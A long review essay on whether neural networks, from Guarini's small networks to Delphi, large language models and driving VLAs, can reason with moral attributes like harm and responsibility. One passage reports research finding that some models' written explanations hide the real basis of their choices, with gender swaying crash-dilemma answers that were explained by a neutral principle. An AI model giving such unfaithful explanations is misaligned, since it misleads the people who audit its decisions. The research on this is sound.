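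For the fifth claim, suppose developers add a language output to the Motion network and it produces the sentence "I braked early because the child could be badly hurt." This explanation would be false, because severity has no effect on that network's braking, even though on an ordinary street it would sound right and fit what the car did.

People often fail the test of truthful self-explanation too. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) reviews research on "bounded ethicality", in which unconscious influences such as implicit prejudice lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. If moral reasoning required truthful self-explanation, much human moral judgement wouldn't qualify.

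### Whether reasoning needs symbols

According to an older argument, ordinary neural networks have the wrong structure for any kind of reasoning. The argument is against connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units can explain intelligence. As Kim and colleagues recount, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think "Mary loves John" can also think "John loves Mary". Symbols explain this easily, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement and the same rules apply to both. A network that works purely by association might learn one without the other.

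Kim and colleagues extend the argument to morality. Someone who can reason that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary gratuitously can also reason that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane gratuitously. They think such a person has a general rule, that it is wrong for any agent x to lie gratuitously to someone, and applies it to Jane's lie. They conclude that moral reasoning is "fundamentally rule-based".

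Paul Smolensky replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn in the same year. According to Kim and colleagues, he proposed that networks are suited to perception and intuition, while formal knowledge that a culture writes down and passes on needs symbols and rules. Kim and colleagues broadly agree. Their hybrid design expresses ethical principles in formal logic and uses machine learning to help establish the facts to which the principles apply. Gros and colleagues want something similar for vehicles.

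Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a reason to doubt that association alone will produce systematicity, but they did not show that no trained network can have it. Systematicity shows up in behaviour, so researchers can test for it by swapping Jane and Mary, or the two cyclists. Kim and colleagues note that many connectionists responded to the challenge by building more structure into their networks, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that networks will eventually need something like rules.

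Even if moral reasoning requires rules, it does not follow that people must supply them. A network might acquire the rule-like structure through training.

### Competence without fixed rules

Some philosophers doubt that human moral competence consists of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines generalists as those who think morality is best understood in terms of moral principles, and particularists as those who deny this. It suggests that Aristotle might be called the forefather of particularism, since he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part" and that no theory can fully deal with every particular case.

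Killing in self-defence illustrates the dispute between generalists and particularists. A principle against killing seems to give the wrong verdict in such cases, so a generalist amends it to "killing is wrong except in self-defence". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that particularists resist the amended principle even when it gives the right verdict. They think the particular features of the case determine whether the act was wrong, and the principle merely matches that verdict.

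Jonathan Dancy's version is among the most radical. Marrone (2021), a critic of Dancy, summarises it in *A particularistic moral mind* as the view that there are no general or universal moral principles, and that a person who acts morally is not someone who has them. When other philosophers asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong, Dancy pointed to neural networks. A network follows rules when it updates its weights, but those aren't moral rules, and it may still learn to sort right acts from wrong ones.

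If Dancy is right, the absence of moral rules in a driving network is not a flaw. The remedy, a list of attributes with fixed weights, would be a poor model of how a good person judges.

There are positions in between. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, in a 2013 article in the journal *Topoi*, distinguishes total standards from contributory ones. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, every killing is wrong, regardless of other considerations. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act but can be outweighed. A strong contributory standard also specifies how much killing counts against an act, while a weak one specifies only that it does.

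Traffic offers many reasons to prefer weak standards. Riding through a red light adds to a cyclist's responsibility for the danger, but it should add less if she is six years old, and it may add nothing if the light has been stuck on red for ten minutes. A goal function that multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds up the results uses strong standards. It will treat the six-year-old like an adult unless its designers include a term for how age and responsibility interact.

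Guarini defends weak standards with a case about people trapped in a cave. A large man is stuck in the only exit, and they can all escape if they kill him. In a second version they need only wound him gravely, and in a third they just ask him to push harder. Killing him is morally much closer to wounding him than to asking him to push. This is easy to explain if killing still counts against the act even when saving everyone outweighs it. If the need to save everyone cancelled the wrongness of killing, killing him would be no more troubling than asking.

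He also argues that features must have some tendency that carries over between cases. Otherwise, a learner would have to store a separate verdict for every case and would have no basis for judging a new one. Dancy partly accepts this, allowing that features have a default direction that context can reverse. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can state, briefly enough to be useful, when the direction reverses.

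### Guarini's networks and the cases of Jack and Jill

Guarini tried out Dancy's suggestion by training networks on moral cases. Wallach (2007) describes the first experiment in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*. Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases. For example, Jack killing Jill was permissible if it saved innocent lives and impermissible if it made him a lot of money. The network was then relatively good at classifying 38 further cases.

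However, the network could end up biased for or against one sex unless the training cases had Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. What it learned about Jack killing Jill did not automatically apply when Jill killed Jack, which is the kind of failure Fodor and Pylyshyn would lead one to expect. Wallach left open whether larger training sets would fix the problem.

The network in the 2013 article was still tiny. It received each case one phrase at a time, with each phrase coded as eight numbers. It had 24 hidden units and another 24 that stored a copy of their activity, so that the network could take account of earlier phrases. The vocabulary consisted of two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. A single output was meant to reach 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Training went much better when Guarini supplied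 a verdict on each partial case as the phrases arrived, instead of only at the end. He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

Guarini modelled some of the cases on a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for the next nine months. Thomson asks whether you may disconnect yourself. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible if it frees a person from an imposed burden, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. There were four training cases and 33 test cases of each kind, and the network classified all of them as he intended.

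The network might have learned "killing to escape a burden" as one indivisible item, or learned separate weights for the killing and the escape. Guarini tested the parts separately. The network classified a bare killing, with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. He then replaced "kills" with a code the network had never received, leaving only the freedom from a burden, and the network classified the case as permissible. This suggests that killing counted against the act and outweighed the freedom from a burden, which counted in its favor.

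He also looked for the directions in which the activity of the hidden units varied most across all 326 cases. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the main direction. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents shifted a case one way, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering shifted it the other. Guarini had given the network no information about which cases were alike.

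Oddly, the network classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible but placed it closer to the permissible cases in this internal space. According to Guarini, freedom outweighed killing in the hidden units, and the weights leading to the output then reversed this without changing the direction in which either one counted. He concludes that the network is best understood as having weak contributory standards, implicit in its weights. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, had already used such networks to question whether they support Dancy's position.

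Measured against the five claims, this is a respectable result for a network with 24 hidden units. Guarini could read the moral features from the network's activity, changing those features in the input changed the verdict, and the network handled the unseen burden cases consistently. The evidence about the hidden units is weaker because he mapped their activity instead of altering it. He also acknowledges that a different measure of distance could give different similarities.

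The network could not satisfy the third claim. It received "kills" as eight numbers with no connection to bodies, injury or death. If Guarini had used the same code to mean "whistles at" and kept the verdicts the same, the network would have learned the same thing. Guarini supplied the moral attributes himself, in the 18 phrases he chose. His experiment is therefore some evidence that a network can learn how to weigh attributes a person has picked out, without anyone setting the weights by hand, but no evidence that it can find those attributes in a camera image. Later researchers trained much larger networks on moral judgements in ordinary language. One example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

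Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, objects that networks like Guarini's contain no rules and produce none, so how they get from input to verdict may be "ethically uninterpretable". Guarini's analysis partly answers this by giving an ethical interpretation of what happens in between, but the interpretation is his own, and the network could not have produced it.

This matters most when someone has to change a verdict. People who think it permissible to disconnect the violinist sometimes decide that a killing they had condemned is permissible too, because the two cases seem alike. Others look for a difference that justifies separate verdicts. Guarini's early network could do neither, and he concluded that classifying cases can't be the whole of moral reasoning. He also concluded that particularists underestimate the role of principles, because finding the difference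 that matters between two similar cases seems to require stating a rule. He argued that a machine with no way to question its original training would be only as good as its designer, who would have to get everything right from the start.

By 2013 Guarini had suggested that a second process might use the network's hidden activity to put its implicit standards into words, though it could get them wrong. In the 2010 article he had required that a standard be "surveyable", meaning short enough for a person to reason with consciously, though a computer can use much longer ones. He estimated that the more than 200 million lines of code in one operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes, and no one could argue from a moral principle of that length. Engineers who retrain a driving network still need a standard they can state and defend to decide which new examples are right.

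## What language models show about learned moral reasoning

Guarini chose his network's moral vocabulary himself, whereas a large language model learns its vocabulary from text. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions. It stores what it learns in billions of weights, so it is as sub-symbolic as any pedestrian detector. Yet if someone describes the cyclist on the narrow road to it, it will write a sensible paragraph about who might get hurt and who would be to blame.

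This is a problem for the 2025 claim by Gros and colleagues, which is about neural networks in general. If a language model can name harm and responsibility, apply them to a new case and weigh one against the other, then being a neural network doesn't prevent a system from doing so. The obvious objection is that the model has only learned what written moral reasoning looks like.

### ETHICS and Delphi

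Early research treated moral judgement as a prediction task, in which a model reads a short description of a situation and predicts the verdict most people would give. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset for this purpose, with over 130,000 examples covering justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and everyday moral common sense. After extra training on the dataset, language models of the time had what the paper calls "low but promising" performance. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, and better still when the prompt included similar examples from the training set. They took this as a sign that learning common human values is not the hard problem in AI ethics.

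Newer scores vary widely by model and dataset. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 picked the moral action 98.8 per cent of the time in Moral Stories, a set of short narratives that each offer one moral and one immoral action. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of judgements about everyday social norms, all three models scored between 50.2 and 56.8 per cent. A near-perfect score on one moral dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

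To build Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 11 billion weights, already trained to answer common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* reports that, on situations it hadn't seen, Delphi's judgements matched those of the human annotators 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.

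That comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on the same kind of question. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included worked examples. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the data, so it probably learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on ordinary text.

Delphi could also handle some combinations of a simple act and added context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also moved by the same amount. Unlike Guarini's network, Delphi took ordinary sentences as input.

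Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that once the Delphi website opened to the public, visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

Jiang and colleagues later measured some of these failures using statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, and with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall rate to 0.2 per cent. Many of the disagreements may have arisen because the first wording can describe the world as it is, where poor people often don't get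 their rights. But some errors remained, including some about homeless people.

Another criticism is that Delphi mixed moral judgements with other kinds. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) cites its judgements that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues reply that they included such judgements deliberately, because some moral psychologists see no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That may be reasonable for a general model of social approval, but it would be a poor choice for a vehicle, which needs to distinguish injuring a cyclist from being rude to her.

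The Delphi team also built a hybrid that resembles what Gros and colleagues want. It splits a situation into parts, rephrases it in several ways, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It then adds verdicts from ten written principles, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", and searches for the overall judgement with the fewest logical conflicts. This made the system 3.7 per cent more robust on extreme cases designed to make it fail, but reduced its performance on ordinary ones by 2 per cent. People can also trace a verdict back to the principles and partial judgements behind it. The written principles improved a network that was already fairly good at recognising morally relevant features in text, which is evidence for combining the two and some evidence against the idea that networks can contribute nothing to moral reasoning.

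### Moral concepts inside the network

Correct verdicts could still come from superficial patterns in the wording, so several groups have looked inside the models. When a language model processes a phrase, its activity at any layer is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found a "moral direction" in this space for an early model called BERT. Acts that people approve of lay towards one end and acts they disapprove of towards the other, and these positions agreed well with human ratings. But a single direction from bad to good can't distinguish an act that is harmful from one that is merely unfair.

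Later work looks for separate directions, usually based on Moral Foundations Theory. According to this psychological theory, people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral foundations on three small open models. Every training example paired a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The six resulting directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average for a matched set of non-moral concepts was 0.013. Probes also identified, with 94.2 per cent accuracy, dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as that of a nurse who breaks protocol to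 relieve a dying patient's pain.

This shows that the information is present. Reblitz-Richardson makes the stronger claim that the model "represents moral tension itself", but the dilemma probes only had to distinguish a dilemma from a neutral sentence. The study also doesn't establish whether the six directions share something moral or just emotional intensity.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested whether such directions affect what a model does. For each foundation, they averaged a model's internal activity over short stories about, say, care, and subtracted its average activity over contrasting stories. This gave a direction v. They then added some of it to the model's activity h while it answered questions:

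h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the moral foundation and a negative α weakens it. The models answered questions from a psychological questionnaire that measures how much each moral concern matters to someone. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted in the expected direction and roughly in proportion to α. Moderate steering left the models' general abilities intact, so the shifts weren't just caused by damage to the models.

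This is causal evidence and much stronger than a successful probe, but it has limits. The researchers picked the layer for each model by how well it responded to steering, which inflates the success rate. Answering a questionnaire about values is also quite different from deciding a particular case. Finally, steering shows only that a direction can change the answer, and the model may not normally rely on that direction.

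*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) comes closest to separating a moral attribute from the behaviour that usually accompanies it. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, so a direction that seems to represent harm might only represent refusal. The researchers found two directions. Steering along one reversed the model's judgement of whether an instruction was harmful, while steering along the other could make the model refuse without always changing that judgement. The model therefore uses some information about harm that is distinct from refusal. However, the study tested judgements about typed instructions, not about situations in which someone was in physical danger.

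### Putting the Moral Machine to language models

Language models take text as input, so researchers can give them the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas almost unchanged. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 this way. A typical prompt describes a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In Case 1 it drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on red, and in Case 2 it swerves into a barrier and kills its three younger passengers. The model has to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

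Researchers use thousands of such answers to calculate an average marginal component effect for each attribute. This is how much the chance of sparing someone changes when that attribute changes, for example from elderly to young, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. Like people, the models broadly favored saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but most of them also seemed to favor less fit characters over fitter ones, which people did not.

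The models' preferences were also more extreme than people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes them as "almost deterministic". If three-quarters of people would spare the larger group, for instance, a model might spare it nearly every time. In a fleet of vehicles that all ran the same model, a moderate majority preference would then become a policy with almost no exceptions.

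Later studies used many more models. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 and found that proprietary models and open ones with more than 10 billion weights came relatively close to human preferences. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended this to 75 configurations and measured each one's distance from people as:

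D = √ Σₖ (mₖ − pₖ)²

Here mₖ is the effect of attribute k on the model's choices, pₖ is its effect on people's choices, and the sum covers nine attributes. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by only about 21 per cent, and size explained about half of the variation in distance. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among small models.

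A small D isn't the same as good moral judgement. People in the original study tended to favour the physically fit, so a model that gives fitness no weight scores worse than one that shares this preference. Human preferences also differ between countries, so there is no single answer for a model to match. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that the same model's preferences changed with the language of the prompt.

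### What happens when the wording changes

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's first experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed nearly all of the model's apparent preferences.

The model had mostly been choosing based on the label. With the new labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" when it gave a valid answer. A preference for one label could look like a moral preference because the scenarios were unbalanced. Choosing Case 1 would save the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving the larger group.

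Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models. The changes included swapping the order of the options and ending the instruction with a question mark. The best of the four, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.61 per cent of scenarios. To see whether any single attribute produced stable answers, they used about a thousand scenarios for each, in which the two groups differed in that attribute alone. They counted an answer as flipped unless it was the same under the original prompt and under two versions of a changed one, with the old labels and with the new. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B:

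| Attribute that differs | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of people | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

Tossing a coin would produce flips in 75 per cent of cases, since three tosses all match only a quarter of the time. The model was therefore close to random on gender, which many people would consider the right result. It was far more stable when choosing between humans and pets or between more and fewer lives.

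Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. That seems right for the smallest models, but for Llama-3.1-70B the table fits a milder conclusion, that it had two fairly stable priorities and few others. With the original labels, it also chose correctly over 99 per cent of the time when the alternatives were killing people and sparing them. Still, listing Case 2 before Case 1 changed its choice in 73 per cent of the scenarios about numbers of people, although the order would not matter to anyone who cared about saving more lives.

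The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested somewhat newer and larger ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Superficial changes to the text flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts. This is mostly noise, because the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13 per cent of the time when asked the identical question again. Telling the same story from a different point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. The flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases.

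A model's verdict should change when morally relevant facts change, and only then. A model that never changed its verdict would be as worrying as one that changed it over a label. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), nearly all of 22 models changed their judgements when researchers varied the consequences of an act, its emotional weight or how close the people involved were to each other. These factors also sway people, and at least the consequences should count, so not every change was a failure. Current evidence suggests that larger models are much better than small ones at separating relevant changes from irrelevant ones, but not reliable enough to leave a close decision to a single prompt.

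### Whether it is only imitation

Even a model that makes stable moral judgments might only be imitating its training text. That text contains many examples of people condemning cruelty and excusing accidents, so the model can produce suitable sentences without responding to the cruelty or the accident itself. Researchers sometimes call this "moral mimicry".

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that models only repeat judgements they have read. Few people have written about killing a bear to please a child. To predict what people would say about a new combination, a model needs some internal representation of the features they respond to, and the steering experiments found candidates for such representations. Yu and colleagues also found the directions in models that had only learned to predict text, before any training to behave well. They derived the directions from short stories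 written for research, but the directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, though only slightly for some models and moral foundations.

If the objection is instead that learning from other people's words can't produce real moral reasoning, it applies to humans too. Children learn much of what they know about fairness from what adults tell them, and few people would call their later judgements fake for that reason.

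Imitation does explain where models are likely to go wrong. Delphi's errors about poor and homeless people probably came from how people write about them. Reblitz-Richardson found that the models' moral directions didn't fall into the two categories that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, one concerned with protecting individuals and one with binding groups together. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different categories, and he attributes the pattern to the statistics of the training text. (The test was too small to rule out the predicted grouping.) A model that learns morality this way will weigh harm and fairness roughly as its sources do, including where they are prejudiced. This is a serious reason not to let it decide how much protection a pedestrian gets, but a model can only have this flaw if it has learned something about morality.

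### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* notes that earlier studies found the reasoning a model writes out is often a rationalisation after the fact. A language model's explanations are therefore less of an advantage than they ought to be over a network that only outputs a steering angle.

An easy test is to check whether a model's explanation contradicts its choice. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems with various ethical instructions. When told to be altruistic, the models intervened 76 per cent of the time, and their explanation conflicted with their action in 6 per cent of cases. With an instruction based on virtue ethics, the figures were 80 and 5 per cent. These low conflict rates are only mildly reassuring, since a false explanation can still fit the choice.

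Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a harder test. If an explanation reveals how a model really decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. They asked other language models to make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is their accuracy with it. For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so G is 30 per cent.

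G ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, in tests covering medical, business and moral decisions. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own workings that another model could not supply.

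Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, however, were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one Moral Machine case, the car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Under the principle it had cited, it would have driven on both times, so gender had evidently affected its choice in a way the explanation left out. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

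An investigator who read only the first explanation would have concluded that the model treats men and women equally. Finding out otherwise required running the second case, which investigators can do with any network, including one that can't explain itself.

### What carries over to a network trained on driving

Language models can handle moral attributes, so being a neural network does not rule out that ability. The networks in these studies contain distinguishable information about harm and fairness, and changing that information changes their answers. They also combine moral considerations in new cases, although small models do it badly and irrelevant details can mislead even large ones. Showing that a driving network can't do this requires evidence about that network, which the same probes and steering techniques could provide.

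Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure can emerge from "the statistical regularities of language alone". Language is unusually rich in such regularities because people constantly use it to accuse, excuse and praise one another. A perception network trained only on camera images and labels learns from very different data. A pedestrian detector, for example, is trained only to find people in images, and representing the fact that they could be killed would not help it find them.

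The text experiments also skip the hardest part of the job, which is working out the morally relevant facts. A Moral Machine prompt includes the facts that the three people are elderly, are crossing on red and will die. A vehicle would have to infer all of this from pixels, and could only estimate the probability of the deaths. Whoever writes the prompt supplies the attributes from outside, as Guarini did. Some newer driving models include a language model, which might bring its moral concepts with it, but the model's ability to talk about those concepts doesn't show that they affect the driving.

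A network that learns to drive by copying people falls somewhere in between. Suppose its training data contain two recordings of a cyclist swerving in front of a car. In one she has just ridden through a red light, and in the other her light was green. Police reports, insurance letters and local news stories would all have treated the two incidents differently, and a language model could have learned from that difference. But the human driver brakes equally hard in both recordings, so nothing in them teaches the driving network that the colour of her light has anything to do with blame.

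## What networks that drive have learned about harm and people

The networks in an automated vehicle have different jobs, and each learns only what its job requires. A pedestrian detector is trained to find people in images. A driving policy, the network that chooses the vehicle's path, is usually trained to imitate human drivers. Some recent policies are also trained to write a reason for each manoeuvre. The claims Gros and colleagues make about neural networks in general hold better for some of these systems than for others.

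### Detectors that miss some people more than others

Detectors almost certainly do not reason by moral attributes, and neither do simpler instruments such as speedometers. But a detector can still expose some people to more harm than others.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, all state of the art at the time, on four widely used datasets. The researchers labelled the pedestrians by gender, age and skin tone, then compared how well the detectors found each group. The detectors were significantly worse at finding children than adults. At night, their performance also differed significantly by gender, which the researchers connect with women's safety after dark. Overall, the detectors performed about equally well on pedestrians with light and dark skin, so this test doesn't support the concern that Gros and colleagues raised about darker skin.

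A gap like the one for children can arise without anyone intending it and without the network representing age at all. Suppose that children make up 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the training images, and that a change to the detector would make it miss one adult fewer in every hundred but ten children more in every hundred. The overall miss rate would change by:

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (+10) = −0.45 percentage points

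The changed detector misses fewer people in total, so it has a lower loss under ordinary training. These figures are invented, but training with any loss that only counts errors can reduce total misses while increasing them for one group. Children are also smaller in the image and more easily hidden by parked cars. Comparing detection by age alone can't separate these causes, so there is reason to also compare it by pose and by how much of a person is hidden, as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does.

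A vehicle that misses a child in one image may still avoid hitting her, because it takes many images as it approaches. Robotaxis often have lidar as well, which measures her distance regardless of how she looks. The 2023 results may therefore not hold for the detectors on the road today. To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on newer detectors with the same labels.

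If the gap remains, developers can collect more images of children or add a penalty for unequal miss rates to the training loss. Either way, someone has to decide that differences by age matter and that miss rates are the measure to equalize, because the detector can't make that judgement. This is a good argument for specifying moral attributes from outside the network, although here developers would apply them during training and testing, before the vehicle is on the road.

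Prediction networks come closer to representing danger, because they have to forecast whose path will cross whose. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the early and late layers of driving models, and on the raw input for comparison. It applied the same method to SMART, a network that forecasts the paths of many road users at once. The driving models suppressed vehicles that were clearly irrelevant, but in near-collisions they didn't emphasise the dangerous vehicle early enough. The study also intervened on the models' internal predictions. More accurate predictions led to safer plans, which suggests that the models use this information.

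Models that forecast paths seem to represent something like the chance of a collision, but forecasting doesn't require them to represent how badly a collision would hurt someone.

### What a network picks up by copying drivers

A policy trained by imitation can absorb a moral habit without any variable for it. If developers use the squared-error loss and have plenty of data, the network's output approaches the average of what drivers did in situations that look alike:

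f*(x) = E[a | x]

Here x is the sensor record, a is the driver's action and E stands for the average. Suppose a is the gap that a driver leaves when passing something. If drivers leave 0.8 metres for a parked car and 1.5 metres for a cyclist, the network will learn to do the same if its input lets it distinguish the two. Some of those drivers were afraid of hurting the cyclist, and others were obeying a passing law or protecting their paintwork. The recorded gap is the same in each case, so the network can learn to give cyclists more room without learning why drivers do.

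This works well on ordinary roads, but it can fail when a cyclist looks unusual. A rider on a low recumbent bicycle is as easily injured as any other cyclist, but if the network represents her as more similar to a parked car than to a cyclist, it may leave only 0.8 metres when passing her.

Averaging causes a different problem when drivers disagree. If half the drivers on the narrow road with the double yellow line stay behind the cyclist and half move three metres sideways to pass, the average is a sideways move of 1.5 metres, a close pass that none of them chose. Many newer policies avoid this by generating several possible paths instead of one average path. These policies reproduce the disagreement, so whether the vehicle waits for the cyclist may depend on which path it happens to select.

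Developers can't easily remove an unwanted habit from a trained network. Gros and colleagues point out that a deep network blends information from all its training data, so removing bad examples may disrupt other things it has learned. If a third of the recorded drivers passed cyclists too closely, developers could filter out those recordings and train again, but they would first need to define "too closely".

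Rare conflicts are much harder to learn by imitation. The training loss is an average over all recorded moments. If one moment in 100,000 contains a serious conflict, and the network's squared error there is a hundred times the usual, those moments still add only about 0.1 per cent to the loss, so training does little to correct the mistake. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes policies trained by imitation as brittle in rare, dangerous situations.

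Recordings of skilled driving also contain few of the most instructive moments. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, for moments when a car was still moving at speed towards a stationary obstacle in its path. They found only a handful, because drivers usually slow down or steer away well before then. Moments in which two people are in danger and only one of them caused it must be even rarer. Developers can fill the gap with simulated scenes, as Wayve proposed for GAIA-1, but these have no human driver to copy, so someone has to specify what the vehicle should do.

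Researchers have started to look inside end-to-end policies. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) linked concepts inside such models to the scores they give possible paths, and found that learned correlations with no clear causal basis often affected the predictions. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a single-camera policy in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one. A small add-on network that used these features cut the error in choosing a path by 3.44 per cent, and did better than a similar add-on without them. The features therefore contain information useful for planning, but that information may not include anything about harm.

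None of this proves that an end-to-end policy cannot represent a moral attribute. It is plausible that such policies don't reason by moral attributes, but this hasn't been tested. There is much better support for the weaker claim that they can't be relied on to match society's values in unfamiliar situations.

### Models that write a reason before they steer

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path. Because it builds on a model trained on language, it could use the moral vocabulary of written text when driving. NVIDIA (2026) announced one such model, Alpamayo 1, which it says shows "the logic behind each decision". The company intends these models mainly as teacher models for developers to distil into smaller networks for use in vehicles.

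*Alpamayo-R1* describes a system in which a vision-language model takes camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation linking something in the scene to a driving decision. A separate decoder uses the explanation, among other inputs, to generate a path of about six seconds. Reinforcement learning rewards agreement between the explanation and the path, which according to the paper improved their consistency by 37 per cent. In simulation, the full system had 25 per cent fewer close encounters than a version that only planned paths.

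These results suggest that training a model to explain itself can improve its driving, but they don't show that the explanation governs the manoeuvre. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some VLAs it can't, because the text and the path are separate outputs from the same visual features. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without written reasoning and found only slight differences in their planning scores. Leaving out information about the car's own motion and route cut the scores sharply. But a model trained without explanations may learn to plan in another way, so comparing the two doesn't establish what explanations do in a model trained with them.

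Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly by editing the explanations of four finished models. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and let the model generate a new path from the same images. Because any change of wording might move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

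Δ = d(edited) − d(paraphrased)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning of the explanation altered the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, so the explanation has some influence. In AutoVLA and ORION, having some text in the right place mattered more than its meaning. Changing the meaning had, on average, only about 3 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the explanation or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16 per cent.

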